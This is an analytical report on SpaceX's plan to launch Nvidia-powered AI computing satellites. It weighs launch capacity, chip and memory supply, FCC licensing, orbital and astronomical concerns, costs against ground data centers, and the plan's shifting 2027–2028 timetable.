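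The order is unconfirmed. EconoTimes attributes it to a "report" without naming the publisher, and gives no supplier, price or delivery dates. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, since a gigawatt divided among 6,000 racks is 167 kilowatts each, more than AI1 can supply. Someone may have rounded them. Or someone may have calculated the number of racks from Musk's target, in which case the report would add nothing to what he said in June.

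The timing is also odd, because if all 6,000 racks arrived in 2027, SpaceX would have 3.5 to 7 times as many as it could put into satellites on a steady ramp. It might plan to take delivery over a longer period. It could also install some of them on the ground, where Musk wants to use the same design, so even a firm order wouldn't prove that SpaceX expected to build 6,000 satellites.

SpaceX's annual report for 2026 may help settle the matter. At a plausible $3 million per computer, the order would cost $18 billion, enough that it should show up in the company's reported purchase commitments.

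### Memory and Terafab

Musk said in August that memory was the limiting factor for AI computing, with output growing by around 20 percent a year and demand by 200 percent or more. At those rates, if supply and demand matched at the start of a year, suppliers could meet only 40 percent of demand by the end. These are round numbers from a conversation with analysts, and high prices would discourage some buyers. But even a much smaller gap would leave Nvidia's customers competing for computers.

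The scarcest kind of memory is high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack in layers beside the processor so that data can move quickly between the two. Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of it, so a gigawatt of AI1s would need about 138 million gigabytes. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in volume.

A memory shortage would limit how many computers Nvidia can make, wherever customers put them. AI1 is at no special disadvantage, because it uses as much memory as a rack on the ground. But each computer SpaceX put in a satellite would be one fewer for ground data centers, which could start earning money with it sooner.

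Terafab can't relieve the shortage in time for the first satellites. *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) reported in early December that the project had filed permits in Grimes County, Texas. The first phase is to cost more than $16.8 billion. EconoTimes puts the planned space at over 100 million square feet, about nine times the full size of Gigasat.

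Chip factories take years to start up. Once the building is done, engineers install hundreds of machines and adjust them until enough of the chips work. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. At that pace, Terafab would begin production in about mid-2030. Even if SpaceX and Tesla took half as long, they would miss the 2027 target by most of a year. Neither company has run a factory of this kind.

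### How many Starship flights does a gigawatt take?

A gigawatt of AI1s weighs about 14,300 tons, nearly six times the 2,500 tons that Musk says Falcon rockets launch each year. He estimates that the rest of the world launches around 300 tons, so putting up a gigawatt in one year would take about five times the world's current annual launch tonnage. In the first half of 2026, SpaceX launched at a rate of about 2,080 tons a year, below Musk's figure for Falcon.

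Starship is supposed to carry about 100 tons and fly again soon afterward. At that capacity, launching 14,300 tons a year would take 143 flights, each carrying about 47 satellites. But AI1's folded panels are bulky, so the rocket could run out of room before it reaches its weight limit.

SpaceX hasn't published AI1's folded size, but a rough calculation suggests that 47 satellites would have to be packed very tightly to fit in Starship. If the cargo bay has 1,000 cubic meters of usable space, each satellite gets 21 cubic meters. Each also has about 710 square meters of solar array and radiator. Spread over that area, 21 cubic meters is a layer 3 centimeters thick, which has to include hinges, gaps, pipes and the computer. With 30 satellites, the layer could be 4.7 centimeters thick. The bay also has to hold the mechanism that pushes satellites out, so 30 per flight may be more realistic than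 47.

The orbit could reduce the load too. A rocket that launches eastward from Texas gets a push of about 0.4 kilometers per second from Earth's rotation. One bound for a sun-synchronous orbit has to do without the push, and in total it needs about 0.5 kilometers per second more from its engines. The rocket equation gives the cost:

mass that reaches orbit = original mass × e^(−extra speed ÷ exhaust speed)

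At an exhaust speed of 3.7 kilometers per second, the mass reaching orbit falls by about 12 percent. If the ship weighs 150 tons empty and carries 100 tons of cargo, that is a loss of 30 tons, all of it cargo. A rocket that could lift 100 tons eastward would then carry about 70 tons on this route.

The number of flights for 6,670 satellites depends on which limit Starship reaches first:

| Limit on each flight | Satellites per flight | Flights a year | Average interval |
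|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tons of AI1s at the advertised weight | 47 | 143 | 2.6 days |
| 100 tons, if AI1 weighs 3 tons | 33 | 200 | 1.8 days |
| 70 tons to a sun-synchronous orbit | 33 | 204 | 1.8 days |
| Room for 30 folded satellites | 30 | 222 | 1.6 days |
| Same number as the first V3 flights to orbit | 26 | 257 | 1.4 days |

If SpaceX needs 8,330 satellites for a gigawatt, the figure in every row rises by a quarter. Two of the weight problems could also occur together. If the satellites weighed 3 tons and the rocket carried only 70 tons, SpaceX would need about 286 flights even without that increase.

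### What Starship has done so far

SpaceX introduced the current version of the rocket, Starship V3, in 2026. It shares its name with the Starlink V3 satellites but is a separate design. The Space Review's *Starships are meant to eventually fly* dates its first flight to May 22, and Sky News' *SpaceX launches high-stakes test flight as record-breaking stock market debut looms* (2026) reports that it released mock satellites halfway through. Three more flights followed by mid-November:

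| Flight | Date in 2026 | Path | Cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | May 22 | Suborbital | 20 mock Starlinks |
| 13 | July 24 | Suborbital | 20 Starlink V3s |
| 14 | September 28 | Orbit | 26 Starlink V3s |
| 15 | November 13 | Orbit | 26 Starlink V3s |

The flights were 58 days apart on average, a pace of about six a year. The last interval was the shortest, at 46 days, which is a pace of eight a year. To go from eight a year to 143 by the end of 2027, SpaceX would have to double its flight rate about every three months, and slightly faster to reach 222. Falcon went from about 25 launches in 2020 to about 165 in 2025.

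Starship hasn't carried a full load yet, either. Its two orbital flights each carried around 52 tons, assuming about 2 tons per satellite. The combined total of about 104 tons is less than 1 percent of the weight of a gigawatt of AI1s.

The flight rate depends heavily on reuse. SpaceX has caught several older boosters, the large first stages, with the arms of its launch tower, and flew two of them again in 2025. The ship, the upper stage, is harder to recover because it returns at near-orbital speed and needs a heat shield. No ship had flown twice by October 2026, when Wheatley (2026) reported in *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* that SpaceX would try to catch both stages on its next flight.

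Musk told investors in August that he considered the heat shield problem solved and that the ship from Flight 13 was still floating in the ocean. Surviving one reentry is good evidence that the design works, but weaker evidence that SpaceX can fly a ship again within days, because engineers had not yet recovered or examined the ship.

If SpaceX discarded each ship after one flight, it would need 222 new ships a year to make 222 flights. If it reused them, the fleet it needed would equal the number of flights per day multiplied by the days between each ship's flights. A 30-day turnaround would take about 18 ships, and a 10-day turnaround about six. Even slow reuse would make the factory's job far easier, and a fleet of 18 ships is much more believable than building 222 a year.

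An accident could set the schedule back by weeks. Falcon 9 returned to flight about two weeks after an upper stage failed in July 2024, but SpaceX knew that rocket very well. At the target rate, a two-week pause would leave about 250 finished AI1s on the ground.

### Other cargo for the same rocket

AI1 will have to share Starship with satellites that SpaceX is already under pressure to launch. Starlink V3 alone needs about 37 more flights by the middle of 2027. At that pace, V3 would need 58 flights a year with 26 satellites each, or 30 with full loads of about 50.

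The new satellites for mobile phones also need Starship. Shotwell told investors that launching them was a near-term priority and that she expected service to start at the end of 2027. SpaceX also has to show that Starship can transfer propellant in orbit and dock with NASA's Orion spacecraft, in a mission planned for 2027. Its first landing of astronauts on the Moon is due in 2028, and the ship for that mission has to refuel in orbit from a series of other Starship flights.

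In the second half of 2027, AI1 would have to compete for launches with several programs that already need the same rocket. SpaceX could give AI1 priority, but V3 satellites are already flying and add capacity for paying customers, so delaying them to launch an untested satellite would be expensive.

Musk's answer is to fly Starship much more often. In an August webcast, he predicted that it would probably be making at least one flight a day within a year. At 365 flights a year and 30 AI1s per flight, SpaceX could launch a gigawatt of AI1s, keep V3 on schedule and have more than 80 flights left over. In the same webcast, he said Flight 14 would launch at the end of August, but it flew four weeks later.

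### Launch sites and flight limits

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses American rocket launches, and environmental reviews limit how many each site can host. A 2025 review allowed 25 Starship launches a year from Starbase, in Texas. The FAA has since approved Starship launches from Pad 39A in Florida, as KeepTrack's *FAA Approves Starship Launches from LC-39A, FCC Accepts Orbital Data Center Filing* reported. The limit there is 44 a year. An Air Force review allowed another 76 a year from nearby Pad 37.

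Together the three sites could host 145 launches a year under those limits. Launching a gigawatt of AI1s would take 143 of them with every rocket fully loaded, leaving two for V3. At 30 AI1s per flight, SpaceX would need higher limits even if it launched nothing else. One flight a day would be two and a half times the combined limit.

The Starbase limit of 25 launches a year matters sooner. In August, SpaceX was still preparing both Florida sites for Starship. If only Starbase were open in the first half of 2027, the 37 V3 flights planned by June would exceed its limit for the whole year. SpaceX therefore has to open a Florida pad quickly or persuade the FAA to raise the Starbase limit, which the agency has previously raised from five.

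The route to a sun-synchronous orbit may need extra approval. A rocket from Starbase heading toward the South Pole would cross Mexico, and one from Florida would have to follow the coast and pass near or over Cuba. Falcon 9 already flies south from Florida, so the route is possible there, but the FAA would have to accept the risk of a much larger rocket with a short flight record. Musk also said catching a ship at the tower would need regulatory approval.

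### A license for a million satellites

SpaceX applied for the license on January 30, 2026, and the FCC opened the application to public comment five days later. The agency approved it in November. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) notes that no competing system had received approval by then.

The approved satellites seem to include AI1. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives their size as 70 to 75 meters and their altitude as 500 to 1,002 kilometers. Both ranges fit Musk's description of AI1.

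The FCC's main job is to stop radio systems from interfering with each other, and this system uses little radio. *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026) lists the frequencies the FCC approved for backup and emergency links. The satellite operator Viasat had warned of interference from a million transmitters. SpaceX replied that a satellite would use its radio only when its lasers needed troubleshooting, which answers most of that objection.

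The license requires SpaceX to deploy one satellite by November 2033, 10 percent of the total by November 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. These deadlines don't affect the 2027 target, and they are generous compared with the FCC's usual terms, which give operators six years to launch half of a constellation and nine to finish it.

The license deadlines would matter if production stayed at a gigawatt a year. At that rate, SpaceX would launch about 53,000 AI1s from the start of 2028 to November 2035, roughly half of the 100,000 it needs by then. Meeting that deadline would take almost two gigawatts a year. The next deadline is much harder, because going from 100,000 to 500,000 satellites in three years would take 20 gigawatts a year. If SpaceX fell behind, the FCC would probably cut the license back to the satellites already in orbit.

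### Would the satellites crowd their orbits?

Amazon told the FCC that the satellites would form a "wall" in the way of other companies' launches. NASA and other commenters raised concerns about the disposal of old satellites, collisions at high altitudes and debris from aging solar arrays.

SpaceX replied in March that the whole system would occupy only 0.005 percent of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometers. The company imagined a tube one kilometer wide around each of the 1,544 orbital paths in its example layout. The arithmetic is right, since the tubes add up to about 54 million cubic kilometers out of 1.1 trillion.

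But the share of space that satellites occupy is a poor guide to the risk of collision, because paths cross and objects can meet at up to 15 kilometers per second. In the same layout, each sun-synchronous path holds more than 11,000 satellites spaced about 4 kilometers apart, a gap that a satellite covers in half a second. Satellites on one path move together and normally pose little danger to each other, but if one lost control, its neighbors and everything whose path it crossed would have to avoid it.

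SpaceX's best argument is its record. It told the FCC that it had only one inactive satellite in orbit after launching more than 10,000. It plans to release the new satellites at low altitude, where air resistance soon brings down any that fail on arrival. But its record comes mostly from satellites that operate lower than the new ones would. The example layout puts the new ones at about 690 to 1,000 kilometers, where the air is much thinner. A satellite that failed there would stay in orbit much longer than a Starlink satellite at 550 kilometers, although air resistance on AI1's large panels would slow it down faster than it would a compact satellite.

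At the gigawatt rate, the number of dead satellites would still be manageable. If 2 percent failed in orbit, SpaceX would leave about 130 there each year. The same failure rate in a full constellation of a million satellites would leave 20,000.

### Brightness, heat and burning satellites

Astronomers objected most strongly. The European Southern Observatory said the approved project would "fundamentally alter the night sky for everyone on the planet." The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed." The Associated Press article *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026) also reported skepticism among scientists.

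SpaceX aims to keep the satellites fainter than magnitude 7, which is barely visible to the naked eye under very dark skies. It is testing ways to shade the satellites and tilt their panels and radiators. Meeting that goal would protect stargazers much better than observatories, because a magnitude 7 satellite still leaves a streak across a telescope image.

The goal will also be harder to meet than it was for Starlink. AI1's solar array is almost six times as large as a V2 Mini's. If it reflected light the same way, it would look about three times as bright, even from its higher orbit. But the panels of a satellite above the line between day and night face the Sun, so people directly below see them nearly edge-on, which should make the satellite look dimmer.

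The heat from AI1's radiators is a separate problem for astronomy because infrared telescopes can detect it. SpaceX acknowledged that no widely accepted limits exist and said it was working on models and guidelines with the National Science Foundation.

Satellites could affect the atmosphere more when they burn up on reentry than during launch. They leave metal particles, and scientists don't yet know how much these alter the ozone layer or the temperature of the upper atmosphere. Once a fleet growing by a gigawatt a year began to wear out, about 14,300 tons of satellites would burn up annually. That is close to common estimates of the meteor dust that reaches Earth each year, but satellites contain a much larger share of aluminum. If satellites last five years, this would not begin until around 2032.

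SpaceX offered to time some reentries so that scientists could measure their effects, and it plans to start with far fewer than a million satellites. Both steps would produce useful data, but they are only promises. According to Smith, the FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. SpaceX had argued that American environmental law doesn't cover operations in space and that other agencies already review launches. SpaceX may be right about the law, but those reviews cover the rockets, and nobody is responsible for judging the combined effect of a million satellites.

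Opponents could still go to court, but SpaceX notes that a federal appeals court has already upheld the FCC's approach to environmental reviews. A lawsuit would be unlikely to stop the first satellites unless a judge suspended the license during the case.

### Ranking the limits for 2027

The first question is whether Starship can fly often enough. To reach a launch rate of one gigawatt a year in December 2027, SpaceX would have to put about 560 AI1 satellites into orbit that month. That would take 12 flights carrying 47 satellites each, or 19 carrying 30 each, in addition to flights for V3 satellites and other cargo. Starship has flown 15 times since its debut in 2023.

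Nvidia's space computer is the second-biggest risk to the factory's pace, after Starship. A delay to the computer would stop the satellites completely, whereas some could still launch if Starship fell behind. But Nvidia's manufacturers already build similar machines in volume, so going from the first working unit to 560 a month is a smaller step than the one Starship has to make.

Launch sites and flight limits rank third, but they would move up if the Florida pads opened late, since V3 alone could use up Starbase's yearly limit. Memory and general GPU supply rank fourth because SpaceX can move computers from its ground projects. The FCC license ranks last now that SpaceX has it.

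The order of these limits changes if Musk counts satellites when they leave the factory. Nvidia's computer would become the tightest, and rockets and launch limits wouldn't matter, at least until SpaceX ran out of places to store satellites.

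## Does it pay to put the computers in orbit?

Putting the computers in orbit probably won't pay in 2027, compared with running them on the ground. Even if Starship cuts launch prices to a sixth of today's, an hour of computing on an AI1 would cost roughly 50 percent more than an hour in an ordinary data center. Most customers don't care where the computing is done, so SpaceX needs computing in orbit to get cheaper or data centers on the ground to run short of power. If neither happens, SpaceX can still install the computers on the ground, but it will have little use for Gigasat's satellite lines unless it is willing to run them at a loss.

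### The cost of one satellite

Data centers often rent out their processors by the GPU-hour, which is one graphics processor working for one hour. For an AI1, the cost of each is:

cost per GPU-hour = (computer + satellite body + launch + ground links and operations) ÷ (72 GPUs × hours in orbit × share of those hours they actually work)

*Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, assumes that computing hardware costs $25.6 billion per gigawatt, or about $3.1 million for AI1's average of 120 kilowatts. SpaceX hasn't published a price for the rest of the satellite, which weighs 1.6 tons. At $1,000 per kilogram, roughly what outside analysts estimate for Starlink satellites, it would cost $1.6 million.

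Launches now cost about $1,500 per kilogram. Nishball and colleagues write that SpaceX envisions about $250 per kilogram for Starship, or $0.5 million for a 2.1-ton satellite. They estimate that ground operations for one small AI satellite cost about $50,000 a year, and the table uses the same amount for AI1.

The table's ground costs are based on assumed prices of $15 million per megawatt for the building and power equipment, spread over 15 years, and 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, with 35 percent extra for cooling and losses. Those figures also come from Nishball and colleagues. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) puts staff, upkeep and taxes at about $0.3 billion a year per gigawatt.

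| Over five years | AI1 in orbit | Same computer on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | $3.1 million | $3.1 million |
| Satellite body, or share of building | $1.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Launch at $250 per kilogram | $0.5 million | None |
| Electricity | None | $0.6 million |
| Links and operations, or staff and upkeep | $0.3 million | $0.2 million |
| Total | $5.5 million | $4.5 million |
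| GPU-hours delivered | 2.4 million | 3.0 million |
| Cost per GPU-hour | $2.30 | $1.50 |

The satellite costs about a fifth more than an equivalent data center on the ground and does about a fifth less computing, mostly because nobody can repair its failures. Forethought assumes that orbital data centers lose 9 percent of their computing power each year, and Nishball and colleagues assume that radiation faults interrupt computing another 5 percent of the time. Under these two assumptions, a satellite delivers 76 percent of the computing hours it would deliver over five years without failures. On the ground, technicians replace broken parts, and spare capacity of about 5 percent is enough to cover failures.

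Putting the computer in orbit can't make it cheaper. The other costs of keeping it on the ground come to only about $1.4 million over five years, so SpaceX could save at most that much, even if the satellite body and launch were free. If ground facilities cost $40 million per megawatt, the top of the usual range, the limit would be $2.4 million.

The table leaves out interest, which would widen the gap because an orbital operator pays for its power supply in advance, while a ground operator pays for electricity monthly. Nishball and colleagues also assume that investors would at first want a 15 percent return on orbital data centers, compared with 10.3 percent on the ground.

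### Which assumption decides the result?

Changing the launch price and the satellite's working life gives these costs per GPU-hour:

| Launch price per kilogram | Three years | Five years | Seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $5.20 | $3.40 | $2.70 |
| $500 | $3.80 | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| $250 | $3.40 | $2.30 | $1.80 |
| $100 | $3.20 | $2.20 | $1.70 |
| Same computer on the ground | $2.20 | $1.50 | $1.20 |

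Launch price matters most while it is high. Cutting it from $1,500 to $250 per kilogram saves $1.10 per GPU-hour over a five-year life, but cutting it further to $100 saves only about 10 cents more. Even with free launches, a GPU-hour would cost about $2.10. Once launches are cheap, the satellite's working life matters more, since failing after three years instead of five adds over a dollar per GPU-hour.

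The cost of the satellite body is the other big unknown, and it depends more on Gigasat than on Starship. Nishball and colleagues' figures for a 30-kilowatt satellite built with today's technology imply that the body costs about $49,000 per kilowatt. At that rate, AI1's body would cost $5.9 million and a GPU-hour would cost $4.10, even with launches at $250 per kilogram.

If SpaceX could build the body for half the assumed price and avoid all permanent hardware losses, the cost would drop to about $1.55. If launches also cost $100 per kilogram, it would drop to about $1.45, slightly less than on the ground. SpaceX would need all three improvements at once to make orbit cheaper.

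### Break-even prices in other studies

The published break-even prices range from about $100 to $1,000 per kilogram, but they don't all measure the same thing:

| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google researchers, 2025 | Launching the power supply with the cost of power on the ground | Roughly equal at $200 per kilogram |
| Turyshev, 2026 | Building and launching the satellite with building the ground facility, computers excluded | Equal at $250 to $1,000 per kilogram for both together |
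| Forethought, 2026 | All costs over five years | Roughly equal at $100 per kilogram for launch |
| Nishball and colleagues, 2026 | All costs, including interest and spare GPUs | Equal in about 2040 |

In the Google study, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals, Biggs and colleagues (2025) think launch could cost $300 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. At that price, launching a Starlink V2 Mini's power supply would cost about $1,200 per kilowatt for each year of use, which is within the range data centers pay for power. The calculation covers only the launch, not the cost of building the satellite.

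*Orbital Data Centers* (2026), by Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, includes the cost of the satellite as well as the launch. It assumes 40 kilograms of satellite per kilowatt, far more than SpaceX advertises for AI1. With AI1's 18 kilograms per average kilowatt, its formula allows between $560 and $2,240 per kilogram for building and launching the satellite. If AI1 weighs 3 tons, the range falls to between $400 and $1,600. The model above assumes about $1,000 per kilogram, so by this test AI1 could compete with the more expensive ground sites.

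The test compares upfront costs, which favors orbit because a building on the ground outlasts several satellites. But it also leaves out the ground data center's electricity bill, which makes orbit look worse. Turyshev also calculates that losing 10 to 20 percent of the satellites each year would raise the cost of the computing they deliver by 27 to 58 percent over five years.

Forethought estimates that a gigawatt in orbit would cost $48.2 billion over five years with launches at $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50, compared with $36.8 to $42.5 billion on the ground. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter hardware, so lower launch prices account for only part of the savings. At $100 per kilogram, the study budgets about $1.1 million per 120 kilowatts for everything except the computer, roughly half of what the model above gives. It also assumes the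 same spending on chips in orbit as on the ground and applies the 9 percent annual loss only to launch and hardware other than chips. Those two choices account for most of the difference between the study's results and the model's.

The study's launch prices depend on reuse. If each booster and ship flies ten times, a flight costs about $14 million, or $93 per kilogram with 150 tons aboard. A load of AI1 satellites might weigh less than that. Thirty weigh about 64 tons, which would raise the cost to about $220 per kilogram. If SpaceX reused only the booster, as it might have to at first, a flight would cost $41 million, or about $640 per kilogram for the same 30 satellites.

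Nishball and colleagues are much more pessimistic about the present. They put the cost of a GPU-hour at $10.91 in orbit and $2.49 on the ground. Part of the gap comes from their small, expensive satellite, which AI1 should improve on. By the early 2030s, they expect orbit to cost only about 30 percent more than the ground. BCG estimates that orbital data centers cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as terrestrial ones today and thinks they are unlikely to compete on cost even with realistic improvements.

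### SpaceX's case for orbit

Musk estimated in the xAI merger announcement that within two to three years "the lowest-cost way to generate AI compute will be in space." Sunlight is the strongest part of the argument. Forethought calculates that a panel in the right orbit collects three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on the ground, without the batteries a solar-powered data center needs at night. But electricity makes up only about 14 percent of the ground cost in the table, so even free power wouldn't save much.

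Cooling could also be cheaper in orbit. Forethought estimates that lightweight carbon-fiber radiators could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram and would make up 2 to 5 percent of the total cost, less than cooling costs on the ground. At that performance, AI1 would need 420 to 880 kilograms of radiator to shed 150 kilowatts, a large share of the satellite's 2.1 tons. Nobody has deployed radiators like these at the necessary scale. The radiators on the International Space Station cost $340 to $500 million, according to Nishball and colleagues, though that technology is 30 years old and wasn't designed to be cheap.

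SpaceX can also avoid the wait for a grid connection, which is about seven years in northern Virginia. Data center companies already avoid it by generating electricity on site, mostly with gas, which raises the cost of a facility from $12–15 million to $15–20 million per megawatt. Even an extra $5 million per megawatt adds only $0.2 million to the five-year cost of one AI1-sized computer, far less than the satellite body costs. Gas turbines also have long waiting lists, which limits this option.

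On the ground, SpaceX has to deal with neighbors. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that it is trying to buy hundreds of homes near its Colossus sites, partly to settle noise complaints and partly to house construction workers. Buying 500 homes at $300,000 each would cost $150 million, about as much as 27 AI1s. Local opposition becomes a strong argument for orbit when it stops construction altogether, because money can't solve the problem then.

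Nishball and colleagues model a case in which additions of data center capacity on the ground peak in 2028 and stay low while chip production keeps growing. The price of orbital computing would then come close to the price on the ground by the early 2030s, and companies would use it because they had nowhere else to put their chips. In the researchers' main forecast, though, data center capacity outside China could grow from 89 gigawatts in 2026 to as much as 338 in 2030. Chips run short before power does in that forecast, and putting computers in orbit wouldn't relieve a chip shortage.

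### Altman and other critics

In February 2026, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called the idea of orbital data centers "ridiculous" under current conditions. He said rough arithmetic on launch costs and the price of power on Earth showed the idea wasn't ready, and he asked how anyone would fix a broken GPU in space. He thought it might make sense someday but wouldn't matter at scale this decade. Altman isn't a neutral judge, because OpenAI competes with SpaceX's AI business and has committed to huge data centers on the ground.

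His arithmetic is right at today's prices. Launching an AI1 at $1,500 per kilogram would cost $3.2 million, five times the cost of the electricity the same computer would use on the ground over five years. At $250 per kilogram, the launch would cost slightly less than the electricity. SpaceX's answer is Starship, which its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, says should cut launch costs to a tenth of Falcon 9's.

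In a February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Musk answered the point about repairs by saying that most bad GPUs fail early, so SpaceX can find them on the ground, and that the rest are quite reliable. Testing before launch would help. If it cut the annual loss from 9 percent to 4, a GPU-hour would cost about $2.00 instead of $2.30. But Nishball and colleagues report that 3 to 6 percent of the GPUs in a ground cluster need a technician each year, even without going through a launch.

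SpaceX can't replace the chips in a satellite after launch. A ground operator can put faster computers in the same building after four or five years and keep using the power supply and cooling. SpaceX would have to throw away a working solar array and radiator along with the old processors, or keep selling slower computing at lower prices.

Orbit also limits what SpaceX can sell. Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites linked by lasers like Starlink's, and finds that training a large model would cost at least 100 times as much in orbit because the satellites' links carry so much less data. Links 100 times as fast would close much of that gap, but messages would still have to pass through many satellites. This shouldn't hurt SpaceX much at first, since Musk expects to use only about 10 percent of its computing power to train Grok, but it could deter customers who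 want to rent capacity for training.

Van Berkel points out that Musk's estimate leaves out the harm to astronomy and any damage to the atmosphere. The model above leaves them out too. SpaceX doesn't have to pay for either, so they don't affect whether the satellites are profitable.

### The cost of waiting for a launch

A computer earns nothing while its satellite is being built or stored before launch. In August, Johnsen told investors that SpaceX's new spending on ground computing was paying for itself in less than a year. The company had just signed $6.7 billion of new contracts covering six months.

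In the model, a ground computer and its full share of the building cost about $4.9 million upfront. To recover that in a year, the computer has to earn about $400,000 a month after expenses. If assembly, launch and checks in orbit took three months, SpaceX would lose $1.2 million in income after expenses per satellite, more than twice the cost of launching it at $250 per kilogram. At a gigawatt of satellites a year, the lost income would total about $8 billion annually.

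This is probably the upper end. The payback of less than a year applies to new contracts signed during a shortage, and SpaceX plans to add so much capacity that prices could fall. Its computers as a whole seem to earn less. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports AI revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter. That is about $15 to $22 a year per watt if SpaceX had between 1.4 and 2 gigawatts running, whereas a one-year payback requires about $41. The revenue includes subscriptions and advertising as well as rent, although some of the computers were training Grok and earned no rent.

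A delayed computer can also earn some of the missed revenue later. Nishball and colleagues estimate that starting 200 megawatts of computing capacity six months early is worth $400 to $500 million. At that rate, a three-month delay to one AI1 would cost only $120,000 to $150,000. The actual cost depends on how quickly rents fall as newer chips arrive. SpaceX can reduce it by installing the computers last and launching soon afterward, but that would leave less time for the testing Musk relies on to find bad GPUs.

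High GPU rental prices would make AI1 profitable too. If a GPU on the ground earned enough to pay for itself within a year, a working AI1 might do so in about a year and a half. At the older contract prices that Nishball and colleagues give, $12–13 million a year per megawatt, an AI1 would bring in about $5.7 million over five years and cost $5.5 million. The same computer on the ground would bring in $7.1 million and cost $4.5 million. While chips are scarce, SpaceX has to choose between the two, and it would make more money on the ground.

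### Thirteen gigawatts on the ground

SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of computers on the ground at the end of June and expected more than 2 by the end of 2026. Its ground plan for 2027 has since grown to about 13 gigawatts. Even at its full target rate, Gigasat would add 8 percent of that in a year. If production starts in the second half of 2027 and rises steadily, the satellites built by December would supply 125 to 250 megawatts, or 1 to 2 percent of the ground plan.

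The plan also weakens the argument that SpaceX will soon run out of power. Musk told investors in August that he wanted 20 gigawatts of power and cooling ready by the end of 2027 and expected to get about 15. He wanted far more than his GPUs would need because the chips cost much more than the equipment that supports them and shouldn't sit idle for lack of it. If he succeeds, the supply of chips will limit SpaceX's ground computing in 2027, and every computer SpaceX puts in a satellite will leave some of that power unused.

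He may not succeed. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, SpaceX had 3.6 gigawatts under construction by November. They had identified sites for more than 9 gigawatts but counted just over 8 gigawatts of power for them, so the surplus didn't exist yet. If ground projects fell behind while GPUs kept arriving, satellites would look much better, provided SpaceX had rockets to launch them.

SpaceX could also build the first satellites at a loss. With launches at $250 per kilogram, each AI1 would cost about $2 million more than the same amount of computing on the ground, or $1.6 to $3.2 billion in total for the 830 to 1,670 satellites SpaceX might build in 2027. The company could accept that loss to gain experience, since Gerut reports that its capital spending was $19.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Musk also has a personal incentive. Nishball and colleagues report that he can earn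 up to 302 million SpaceX shares for computing capacity beyond Earth, but the award requires 100 terawatts a year, 100,000 times Gigasat's first target. Keeping the factory at a gigawatt a year would cost about $13 billion more annually than putting the same computing on the ground, and investors would probably want to see that gap closing before SpaceX expanded to ten gigawatts a year.

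## How has the timetable moved, and how reliable is it?

Between May and August 2026, SpaceX moved up the planned launch of its first AI satellite from 2028 at the earliest to the fourth quarter of 2027. Over the same period, its target date for large-scale production seems to have slipped from the end of 2027 into 2028. SpaceX and Tesla have often missed such dates for new products, by a few weeks to several years, but they eventually reached most of the goals.

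The main statements so far are these:

| Date in 2026 | Statement | First launch | Production and full pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 20 and June 3 | Share-sale filing | "As early as 2028" | — |
| June 8 | Musk's video | — | Rate of 1 gigawatt a year by the end of 2027 |
| Early June | Investor briefings | Demonstrations in late 2027 | — |
| August 4 | Musk, earnings webcast | 2027 | — |
| August | SpaceX's website | — | Thousands of satellites, starting as soon as late 2027 |
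| August 24 | Musk on X | Fourth quarter of 2027 | "Significant scale" in 2028 |
| September 10 | Bret Johnsen, finance chief | 2027 | Further growth in 2028 |
| October 20 | Earnings call | — | Company-wide capital spending to double |

Quartz described the late-2027 flights as technology tests that would not yet earn revenue. It cited a Reuters report based on two people who attended the investor briefings before the share sale. Anonymous accounts are weaker evidence than a filing, but Musk and Johnsen later gave the same year in public.

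Musk's August schedule is compatible with the filing. The filing's "as early as 2028" includes January 2028, which might be only weeks after a first launch in December 2027. SpaceX could also fly a demonstration satellite in 2027 and begin what it calls deployment the year after. *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027* (Ehsan, 2026) argues that the two dates differ by at least a year, but the gap could be much smaller.

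The June target is harder to fit with either. In his August post, Musk said the Nvidia system was due "for launch to orbit in Q4 next year, with significant scale in 2028." If SpaceX were making satellites at a gigawatt a year by December 2027, it would already have reached significant scale that year. Musk didn't say he was dropping the June target. But according to Griessel, Johnsen described the same sequence as the August post 17 days later at a Goldman Sachs conference, so SpaceX is probably working to that schedule.

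The main news from the October call was about capital spending. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that Johnsen expected it to roughly double in the fourth quarter. In August, he had told analysts that both remaining quarters would look much like the second, when SpaceX spent $18.4 billion. That forecast was close for the third quarter but only about half the new forecast for the fourth. The increase was SpaceX's choice rather than a missed target, but it shows how much the company's plans can change in eleven weeks. *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) still gave the launch year as 2027 in early December.

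### Why a filing and a forecast can differ

SpaceX told investors in the filing that its orbital computing plans relied on "unproven technologies, or technologies that do not exist." In May, the space version of Nvidia's computer did not exist, and neither did a Starship that SpaceX could fly repeatedly.

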